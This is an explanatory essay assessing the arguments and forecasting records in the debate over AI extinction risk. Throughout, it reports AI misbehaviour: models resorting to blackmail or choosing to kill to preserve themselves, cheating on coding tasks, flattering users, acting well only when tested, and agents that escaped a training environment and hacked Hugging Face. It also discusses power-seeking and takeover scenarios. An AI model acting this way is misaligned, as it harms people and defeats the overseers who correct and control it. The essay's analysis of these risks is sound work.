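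Still, the book does have premises. S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a passage-by-passage reply to the essay, summarizes them in a paragraph. They are mostly the steps of the argument in MIRI's *The Problem*, in which training gives an AI goals that nobody chose and humanity loses the conflict that follows. The book's Sable chapters show one way this might happen, and the remaining chapters argue that alignment is far from solved and that governments must stop anyone from building a superintelligence until it is.

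*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* goes further and breaks the thesis into four subclaims that must all be true, so that safety assessors can examine each one. The first, that current techniques can reach superintelligence, depends on two others. Capability must keep growing with computing power and data, and no barrier must stop it short of the threshold. Evidence can support or undermine both. The charge that the book has no testable content is therefore too strong, though readers have to work some of that content out for themselves.

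### Human drives or alien ones

Barnett and colleagues' more serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares have almost no evidence. The closest thing to evidence they found was a list of six cases in the book's online appendix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. In a scenario that Anthropic had made up, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. An earlier Claude model regularly cheated at programming tasks. Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became absurdly flattering after an update, and chatbots led some users into delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares think their theory of "alien drives" predicts just this kind of behavior.

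Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are distinctly human, and they point out that Hitler was a real person. They add that such incidents are rare and that most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic.

S.K. has a better example of an alien drive. One version of ChatGPT became obsessed with spirals and got its users to post about them on Reddit, which few humans would do. S.K. also argues that human-like drives would be no comfort, since making such AIs safe could be as hard as stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism. That is a fair warning, but it supports a less extreme conclusion than the book's. Yudkowsky and Soares predict near-certain extinction because they expect an AI's goals to be so unlike human ones that human survival would hardly matter to it. Powerful humans have done terrible things, but hardly any have wanted everyone dead.

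An experiment has slightly changed the mind of one critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had argued that they never established that a capable AI would come to want things at all. When its author reposted the review in September 2026, he disclosed a result that Anthropic had since published. Researchers had asked models to grade transcripts. When told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, the models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When told that a good grade would lead to punishment, they gave good grades 3% of the time. This is some evidence that the models have preferences that affect their work, which is part of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim. But the preference looks like mercy, which fits Barnett and colleagues' "human drives" better than it fits alien ones.

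### What would count against the theory?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is "just not very much evidence" about what it wants, because its makers kept training it until it was friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning could justify any suspicion. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take the second possibility seriously without evidence of a plot.

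Comparing a friendly AI to a coworker who brings cookies leaves out the AI's training. If an office fired everyone who failed to bring cookies, bringing them would be weak evidence of generosity. Yudkowsky and Soares are right to discount an AI's friendliness for the same reason. But weak evidence of good motives isn't evidence of bad ones, so their confidence must have another basis.

They do treat bad behaviour as evidence, and this commits them to more than they may realise. Let H be the theory of alien drives and E the appearance of incidents like the six on their list. The rules of probability require that

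P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)

If seeing the incidents makes the theory more likely, not seeing them would have made it less likely. Suppose someone initially gives the theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks such incidents are 95% likely if it is true and 50% likely if it is false, since careful companies make mistakes too. After the incidents, the theory's probability rises to about 66%. Had there been none, it would have fallen to about 9%. So the theory is falsifiable. If the incidents support it, a few years of steadily better-behaved AIs should make it less likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares could say in advance by how much.

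However, their pessimism predates the incidents. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, and wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment. ChatGPT came out that November. An outsider should conclude that the confidence came from the general argument, and judge that argument rather than the list of incidents.

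S.K. explains why Barnett and colleagues shouldn't expect to catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone. No existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model that wanted to kill everyone would gain nothing by trying. This is consistent with the book, but a theory that predicts no visible plotting until it is too late to respond can't gain support from the lack of plotting, so it has to make other predictions about what will happen before then.

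### Do developers get what they train for?

Much of the general argument rests on comparing training to evolution, and Barnett and colleagues make their best technical point against this comparison. Natural selection can only change genes, which hold very little of the information in an adult brain and nothing that the animal learned during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues therefore think that training is more like a brain learning than a species evolving. They conclude that "you do get what you train for," much as someone who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

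S.K. objects that people often break the rules they grew up with, such as those against extramarital sex. That shows that upbringing is an imperfect guide, but it is still a far better one than the evolutionary comparison suggests.

An incident in July 2026 shows why both sides can feel vindicated. OpenAI was running a large group of AI agents in a training environment that should have kept them apart. According to Singal, the agents found a way to communicate and hacked both Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. Breakthrough Journal adds that earlier training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks and deliberately switched off its usual safeguards. The agents behaved as their training had rewarded them for behaving, which Barnett and colleagues would expect,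 but not as OpenAI wanted, which Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. "What you train for" can mean the behaviour a developer rewards or the behaviour it wants, and the danger depends on how much the two differ.

The incident also bears on the argument that engineers would get only one try, which assumes a sharp line between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs that could. Barnett and colleagues doubt that this line exists. They say AIs will pass through a middle stage in which people can notice problems and correct them, and they compare this stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it.

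The Hugging Face break-in was a middle-stage failure of this kind. It did limited harm and people learned from it, as Barnett and colleagues would hope. But their method relies on developers noticing problems, and in this case an outside victim had to tell them. Whether patching will be enough depends on whether the failures that people survive have the same causes as the one they might not survive, which neither the essay nor the book establishes.

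### Knowing the end without the path

Defenders of the book also object to the demand for tests. They say an argument can be sound without making a dated prediction, just as an engineer can tell from a bridge's plans that it won't hold a loaded lorry, even without knowing when one will cross. That is correct, but the engineer relies on tested knowledge of steel and concrete. Yudkowsky and Soares need similar support for their premises about training, which logic alone can't provide.

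They are also right that nobody can observe extinction in advance. But most well-founded forecasts of disaster come with smaller forecasts that can be checked sooner. An astronomer who expects an asteroid impact, for example, can say where the asteroid will appear in the sky next week. It is reasonable to ask MIRI for some smaller forecasts that its critics wouldn't also make.

MIRI's usual answer is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Nobody can foresee the exact moves the chess program Stockfish will play against an amateur, but it is easy to predict that it will win. Similarly, an atom with a half-life of one minute might decay at any moment, but its chance of lasting an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion.

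In both cases, though, the confidence comes from measurement. Physicists have timed the decay of enormous numbers of atoms. Chess players have ratings, which they earn by playing, and the standard formula turns the difference d between two ratings into an expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99%. Anybody can check the rating formula by counting results, without understanding the moves. No such ratings or past results exist for a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. The chess example answers critics who say that MIRI must describe how the AI would kill people, but it doesn't show that the AI would win or that there would be a contest. Chess players start with opposed goals, whereas MIRI has to prove, among other things, that an AI's goals would be opposed to people's.

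### From useful power to catastrophe

MIRI expects that opposition because an AI with almost any long-term goal would do better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such AIs to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel.

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has also replied to the book in a series of blog posts, examines this step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first, that power would help most agents to reach their goals, is plausible. The second, that most agents would pursue power, doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. The third, which the warning depends on, is that they would pursue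 power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and they might not do so even if the second claim were true. Thorstad, for example, hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

He accepts that training often goes wrong. Researchers once rewarded an agent for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, and it stopped watering them and put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. But these were simple systems, and their mistakes were small. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be technically misaligned but not a threat. To support the forecast of extinction, someone would have to show that training will leave an AI caring so little about people, or so much about something else, that it would accept the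 end of human control.

Thorstad doubts this partly because language models understand morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence because, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, companies train models to produce such answers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face violated their instructions, so understanding a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

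Thorstad's main objection still holds, however. No one has observed misalignment on the scale that the argument requires, and the general reasoning doesn't establish that it will arise. He concludes only that the leading arguments fail to prove the point. A reader who accepts this conclusion has good reason to reject MIRI's 90% but no particular reason to choose 0.1% instead.

### Do the critics meet their own standard?

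If two theories make the same predictions about everything that will happen before superintelligence, neither can be tested against the other before then, and the sceptic's theory is as untestable as MIRI's. Barnett and colleagues say that people will be able to "observe problems, iterate, and course-correct", but they give no date or probability in the essay and don't say what sort of accident would show that course-correction had failed.

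Breakthrough Journal comes closer to a testable claim by saying there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models "subject to reasonable safeguards". One bad incident in a product could overturn that. But sceptics could respond to any disaster by saying the safeguards had been unreasonable, just as Yudkowsky and Soares could use the words "current techniques" to explain away evidence against their claim.

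People can already test parts of the extinction claim by calculation. Breakthrough Journal describes a 2025 RAND Corporation study that tried to rule out particular ways AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though a war might kill billions. It couldn't rule out an AI secretly producing huge quantities of very potent greenhouse gases. The journal asks why an AI that could secretly commandeer that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. Arguments like this are useful because both sides can check each other's calculations, and there could be more of them if warnings named a mechanism.

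Someone who says extinction is almost certain, and wants governments to halt an industry because of it, needs more evidence than someone who says nobody knows. A sceptic who puts the risk near zero needs the same kind of evidence, because that is also a confident claim about an untested technology.

### What a probability of extinction is worth

A p(doom), a person's own estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe, looks precise but often comes from a single overall judgement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to do better by dividing the argument into six premises, which Thorstad quotes: by 2070, (1) people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) safe agents will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the dangerous ones will seek power over humans; (5) they will end up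 disempowering humanity completely; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, gives the probability that all six are true.

The method makes the disagreements visible, but small changes in the probabilities given to the premises can change the answer a lot. Giving each premise 60% produces a result of 5%, while 80% produces 26% and 90% produces 53%. Few people could say whether their confidence in the third premise is nearer 60% or 80%. To get above MIRI's 90% by this route, the six premises would have to average about 98%, or the last four about 97% if the first two are taken as certain. Catastrophe might also come by some other route, which would raise the total.

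Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton critics who regard AI as a normal technology, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. For AI extinction there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so the published figures are personal judgements, and the decimal points make them look like measurements. Forecasters with excellent records on elections and wars can't show that their skill extends to an event that has never happened.

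One answer is that policymakers may not need an accurate estimate of the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse, and would still refuse on learning that the real risk was 3%.

The example works because five minutes is worth so little. Many people would accept a 1% risk of death for an operation they badly needed, and AI's supporters expect benefits on that scale. The example also assumes that the risk is at least about 1%. A rough figure would be good enough if everybody's estimates fell on the same side of that threshold, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median was well below it and the worried group's was far above it.

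Refusing to give a number doesn't solve the problem either. A government that lets companies continue is treating the risk as acceptable, even if it never states a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help across a wide range of estimates. That is good advice for choosing measures such as better security or monitoring, which are worth having whether the risk is 1% or 50%. It helps less with deciding on a halt, the main demand of MIRI and PauseAI, because a halt has serious downsides and is justified only if the risk is high enough, and the estimates of that risk are the least reliable.

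### Making a warning testable

A warning can become testable without turning into a forecast of extinction. Take the common claim that AI companies can't control what their systems want, and that the problem will get worse as the systems improve. Here is one way to make it precise, with invented figures:

| | The usual warning | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Companies can't control what their AIs want, and the problem grows with ability | The leading models of 2028 will disobey explicit instructions at least as often as those of 2026 |
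| Date | None | 31 December 2028 |
| Measure | None | The share of 1,000 long tasks in which a model breaks a stated rule or interferes with its own shutdown |
| Result that would refute it | None | A fall of 90% or more |

Suppose the 2026 models disobey in 50 of 1,000 tasks. If the 2028 models disobey in five or fewer, the claim is false. If the true rate were still 5% and the tasks were independent, the chance of a result that low would be far below one in a billion. A result of 50 or more would support the claim, and everyone would agree beforehand that anything in between left the question open.

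Outside evaluators would have to write new tests after the companies had finished training the models. Yudkowsky has allowed that companies may eventually control chatbot-induced psychosis with patches that "push the weirdness further from view", so less disobedience on familiar tests would not persuade him. If Barnett and colleagues are right that patching makes AIs safer in general, disobedience should fall on unfamiliar tests too. The two sides would then be making different predictions about a result both could observe.

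The new claim is more precise, but it is about models that companies can still switch off, while the warning is about one that they can't. S.K. points out that leading models can probably tell when somebody is testing them, so a good score might mean only that they behave well under observation. The measure also counts failures without considering how serious they are. A fall from 50 failures to five would refute the claim in the table, but MIRI's argument requires only one failure in a powerful enough system.

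## How good is the forecasting record of those who warn?

Nobody has yet run a test like that one, but people who warn about AI have been making predictions since the 1990s, and outsiders can now check some of them. Most of those come from Yudkowsky, whose pessimism shaped MIRI's, and from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which published a scenario with many dates and numbers in 2025.

### Yudkowsky's early predictions

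Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of April 2022 frightened many readers who trusted him. That June, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asked whether Yudkowsky's past forecasts justified that trust, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, which he called extremely high. But he thought newcomers were more afraid than they needed to be, partly because they deferred to Yudkowsky.

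Garfinkel gave six examples, and two are clearly failed predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected people to destroy themselves with it unless superintelligence came first. Garfinkel believes this fear was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the institute's own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also began a new programming language, Flare, and promised in its documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could.

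A third example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write an AI that could reprogram itself and set off an intelligence explosion. Hanson thought computing power and data mattered more. AI companies have since spent enormous sums on both, so Hanson's view has held up better on this point. Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, a project to teach computers common sense by entering facts by hand.

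The other three examples are matters of opinion. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments as almost decisive despite large gaps in them. He also criticised Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments", which go from a theorem about rational choice to the conclusion that a capable AI will act as if it were maximising a single score. And he knew of no place where Yudkowsky had publicly examined his failed predictions. He concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

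### What a list of misses can prove

Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would surely give a better impression. He later explained that some years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the subject, and had come away thinking that a dramatic, overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. He wrote down the examples that came to mind, realised he couldn't defend the general claim, and dropped it.

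Someone who gets 70% of 200 predictions right still has 60 misses for a critic to choose from, so a list of six misses is almost no evidence of a person's success rate. Such a list can rebut the claim that someone's record is exceptional, which was Garfinkel's purpose, since he kept meeting people who thought Yudkowsky's was. He dropped a claim that would have been more damaging, that Yudkowsky's biggest decisions kept resting on mistaken forecasts.

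Several readers objected that Garfinkel had dug up opinions Yudkowsky held when he was very young. One compared this to criticising somebody's high-school essays, and pointed out that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The same reader noted that Yudkowsky had called the 2001 forecast "only a guess". Yudkowsky had also mocked his younger self in print as a "teenaged futurist" who expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. Garfinkel replied that very few 20-year-olds conclude that a new technology is about to kill everyone and then devote years to an organisation meant to prevent it. The early error is more a hint about Yudkowsky's temperament than a mark against his knowledge, which has grown since, because the old forecast so closely resembles the present one.

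The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection, that Garfinkel had left out Yudkowsky's successes. He said Yudkowsky had seen the alignment problem before almost anyone, and that many specialists had since moved towards his view. Ngo argued that most people with spotless records have never made a big claim, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but recommended correcting for that and still taking the ideas seriously, because he thought deference was most useful for deciding which arguments deserve attention.

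Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that the numbers matter to anyone who has to make a decision. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky thought AI was 99.99% certain to kill everyone. If so, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it makes a difference in one case in two, and is worth 5,000 times as much. Ngo thought few real decisions were so simple. Ngo's advice suits a researcher looking for ideas, but MIRI now asks governments to halt an industry, and a habit of overconfidence is a serious fault in a group doing that.

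Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about deference. He had mentioned both Yudkowsky's failed predictions and his long study of the subject without working out how to weigh them against each other. He said he should either have defended the conclusion or presented the post as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are. He stood by his view that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic predictions.

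### MIRI's bets on how AI would be built

The basement scenario was also a prediction about how AGI would be built. Yudkowsky wrote in about 2005 that a good enough theory might let a few brilliant people build it. Deep learning overtook both that idea and MIRI's later mathematics.

Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, defended the group in 2025 by saying that the choice between hand-written programs and deep learning had never been central to its case. He said Yudkowsky had offered only tentative guesses about methods, some of which turned out wrong. MIRI's case, he said, was that any system able to do things like end all wars or invent longevity treatments would be extremely hard to make safe, however it was built. He added that critics often mistake MIRI's illustrations for predictions. For example, MIRI used to argue that a clever enough AI could talk its way out of a sealed computer, because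 people kept proposing to confine AI that way. Companies then connected their AIs to the internet, and some people took this as proof that MIRI had been wrong.

This defence is partly right, because MIRI's argument about wrong goals doesn't depend on any one method. But Sabien also said that deep learning makes the danger worse, because developers grow such systems instead of designing them. Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger rose from around 50% in the early 2010s to near certainty by 2022, as deep learning became the dominant method, and his book with Soares is explicitly about current techniques. If deep learning raises the danger that much, it is part of MIRI's case, and MIRI failed to foresee it. One critic in the same discussion argued that everything depends on whether deep learning differs from human thinking in a way that makes it deadly, and doubted that Yudkowsky knew the technology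 well enough to say.

Yudkowsky has preferred not to name years, so few of his later forecasts can be scored. One exception is from early 2022, when he and Paul Christiano recorded their estimates of the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Christiano, who expected more gradual progress, said 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. An AI performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

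Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky's view of AI progress twice the weight of Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, the same observer should have favored Christiano's view by a factor of only 1.1 (92 / 84). Christiano thought even the factor of two was too large, since neither man had studied the question carefully. Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely, and the bet was about how fast AI would improve, not what goals it would have.

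### A scenario with dates

The AI Futures Project has made far more checkable forecasts. Kokotajlo had written a blog post in 2021 predicting how AI would develop up to 2026. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who didn't notice the 2021 post's date would take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history. Alexander was working with Kokotajlo by then, so his assessment was not independent, but Kokotajlo's post did appear before ChatGPT.

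*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs automate first coding and then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending, the AIs kill everyone. The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but not that AGI would probably exist by then. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, can still expect AGI to come later. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He also said that each added detail makes a scenario more useful to test but less likely to come true as a whole.

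*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with what happened. The table combines its findings with those of two later assessments, the project's own from summer 2026 and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI agents for everyday errands appear in mid-2025, but few people use them | Correct |
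| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | It reached that value in October |
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Early 2026 is the period of "coding automation" | Correct, in the project's view |
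| The leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| By mid-2026 China has merged its AI projects and given computing power top priority | No sign of it |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months |
| OpenBrain's security can withstand criminal hackers and disgruntled employees | Doubtful, since OpenAI and Anthropic aren't secure against their own agents |

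Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), an outside review, similarly found that the agents had struggled with consumers, citing a disappointing shopping trial by OpenAI and Walmart, but had improved enormously at research and coding.

The AI Futures Project summarized the numerical forecasts by estimating how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. At a pace of 75%, something the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 27 months. The estimate was roughly 65% in February and 70% to 90% by summer. That is a good result for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast.

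The forecasters graded their own predictions, however, and the result depends on the method. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating the 15 forecasts individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, partly because seven of them were about computing power. The summer review left out some older forecasts, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had lagged well behind the forecast. That omission may explain part of the apparent speeding-up.

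The scenario's plot depends on AI speeding up AI research, by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, but this speed-up is also its least well measured part. An early randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, whereas Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding four times faster. Kokotajlo guessed a factor of two, for coding alone. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its estimate of the speed-up has fallen since it wrote the scenario.

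### The trouble with the timeline model

Along with the story, the team published a statistical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its staff. In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal took the model apart in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The model used METR's measure of the longest task that AI can usually finish. This "time horizon" was 15 minutes at the start and took 4.5 months to double. In one version, to which the forecasters gave about 40% of their probability, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

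T = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) months

and however large n becomes, the total never exceeds 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. Before four years have passed, therefore, the model has AI finishing tasks of infinite length, wherever it started. A Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a difference of about 36 doublings, and the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

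A curve like this can be a fair approximation over a short period, but titotal found little evidence for choosing it. The team had supported it partly by arguing that companies were releasing new AI models sooner after finishing them. titotal showed that these shorter delays would make progress look faster than it really was. The forecasting model also used the same crucial figure of 10% in every simulation, although it varied other inputs to represent uncertainty.

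Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and accepted some of it. He removed the argument about release dates and let the 10% vary in a new version. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praised the critique's substance but said titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. One member of the team argued that publishing the least bad model available lets other people find its faults, as titotal had.

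The critique weakens the claim that the date came from rigorous modelling, but the scenario's forecasts have to be judged on events, however they were produced. Even that isn't always simple, because the team also published a graph with a mistake in it. METR's time horizon grew during 2025 at 1.04 times the pace expected from the curve the team meant to draw, but at 0.66 times the pace expected from the curve it published.

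### Moving the date

During 2025 the team came to expect AGI later than it had before. In January 2026 Antena 3 in Romania covered a Guardian story about this under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The Antena 3 article quotes Kokotajlo saying that the team had always expected AGI somewhat later than 2027, and it recalls that Gary Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction. The team had added a note to its website in November 2025 to explain what the year meant. It is partly to blame for the misunderstanding because it put the year in the title.

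A few months later the forecast dates became earlier again. The project now tracks the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave new METR data as a reason, but Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model impressed him. That change may be sensible, but no outsider could have predicted or checked it.

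The project still deserves credit for publicly revising its forecasts in both directions. The forecasters published their errors within a year and say their biggest was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI. Yudkowsky has never graded his own forecasts in comparable detail. But nearly all the project's graded predictions so far concern the run-up to automated research. The explosive growth in AI's abilities, the deception of its makers and the deaths come later in the scenario, and a good record on revenue and benchmarks is only weak support for those later predictions.

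### What the 2026 incidents confirm

The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 comes closer to the groups' central worry. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Sabien had already claimed in 2025 that events were bearing out MIRI's predictions about deception, hacking and drives that nobody intended. In one respect the real agents behaved worse than those in the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, who had expected that by late 2025 serious lying would appear only in rigged demonstrations, and that ordinary use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The AI Futures Project was already unsure about that forecast after Grok's "MechaHitler" episode.

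These cases confirm that developers don't reliably get the behaviour they want, even from the best systems. Anyone who believed that AIs would do as they were told, as Karnofsky half expected of his "tools" in 2012, was wrong. But several rival accounts also predict misbehaviour, including Barnett and colleagues' view that AIs do what their training rewards. Narayanan and Kapoor could call the agents faulty software with too much access. If incidents like these were 95% likely on MIRI's theory and 80% likely on a rival one, they would raise the probability of MIRI's theory from 50% to only 54%.

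The number 19 is also hard to interpret. It includes only the cases OpenAI chose to publish, and nobody can work out a rate without knowing how many tasks its agents attempted. A company that looked harder would find more cases. Agents pursuing the same hidden aim across many unrelated tasks would be stronger evidence for MIRI's argument, which concerns systems with lasting goals of their own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were cheating on tasks OpenAI had set them.

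### How the sceptics have done

Sceptics have been no better at forecasting the pace of AI. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd belongs to a community that expects rapid progress, but the numbers are easy to check. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054, but it did so in 2026.

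Todd himself had underestimated the pace of AI progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI scored 94% in September. He judged *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. But he also found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, which counts in favor of those who call AI a normal technology.

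Gary Marcus is the sceptic with the best-documented record. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. An independent audit by davegoldblatt, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, covered 2,218 claims from his newsletter between 2022 and 2026 and also came out in his favour on those that could be tested. However, Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI would soon succeed in mathematics. The forecast came true within 15 months.

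Forecasters can score well more easily if they often predict that something won't happen yet. If AGI arrives in 2040, a person who has said "not this year" every year since 2025 will have been right 15 times out of 16 and will have given no warning. Marcus expects no AGI in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo's median for a much narrower milestone is 2028, so Marcus could be right about both years without showing that he understands AI better. The two also agreed about 2025. Marcus said that agents had not become reliable, and the scenario had described them as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice.

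Long-range technology forecasts have a poor record, whichever side makes them. In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists and found both their results and their reasoning generally wrong, as he recalls in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have done well by comparison, and have earned some trust when they say that AI will soon be able to do much more.

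Those who warn about advanced AI have earned less credibility for predicting what it will do with its abilities than for predicting the abilities themselves. AI's rapid early progress also doesn't directly refute the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, who thought the danger was low but already expected very powerful AI this century. It does weaken one of their reasons, that the world usually changes slowly, though so far the economy has fit that pattern.

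## Do AI researchers share the groups' concern?

Outsiders often ask whether the people who study and build AI are afraid of it, because a good record of predicting revenue and benchmark scores doesn't show how dangerous very powerful AI would be. Each side of the dispute can cite a large survey. In one, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. In the other, only about 3% of researchers named extinction as their biggest worry.

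### A 5% chance of what?

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley that Katja Grace leads. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2023 round. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, at random:

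| What chance do you give that... | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

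The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

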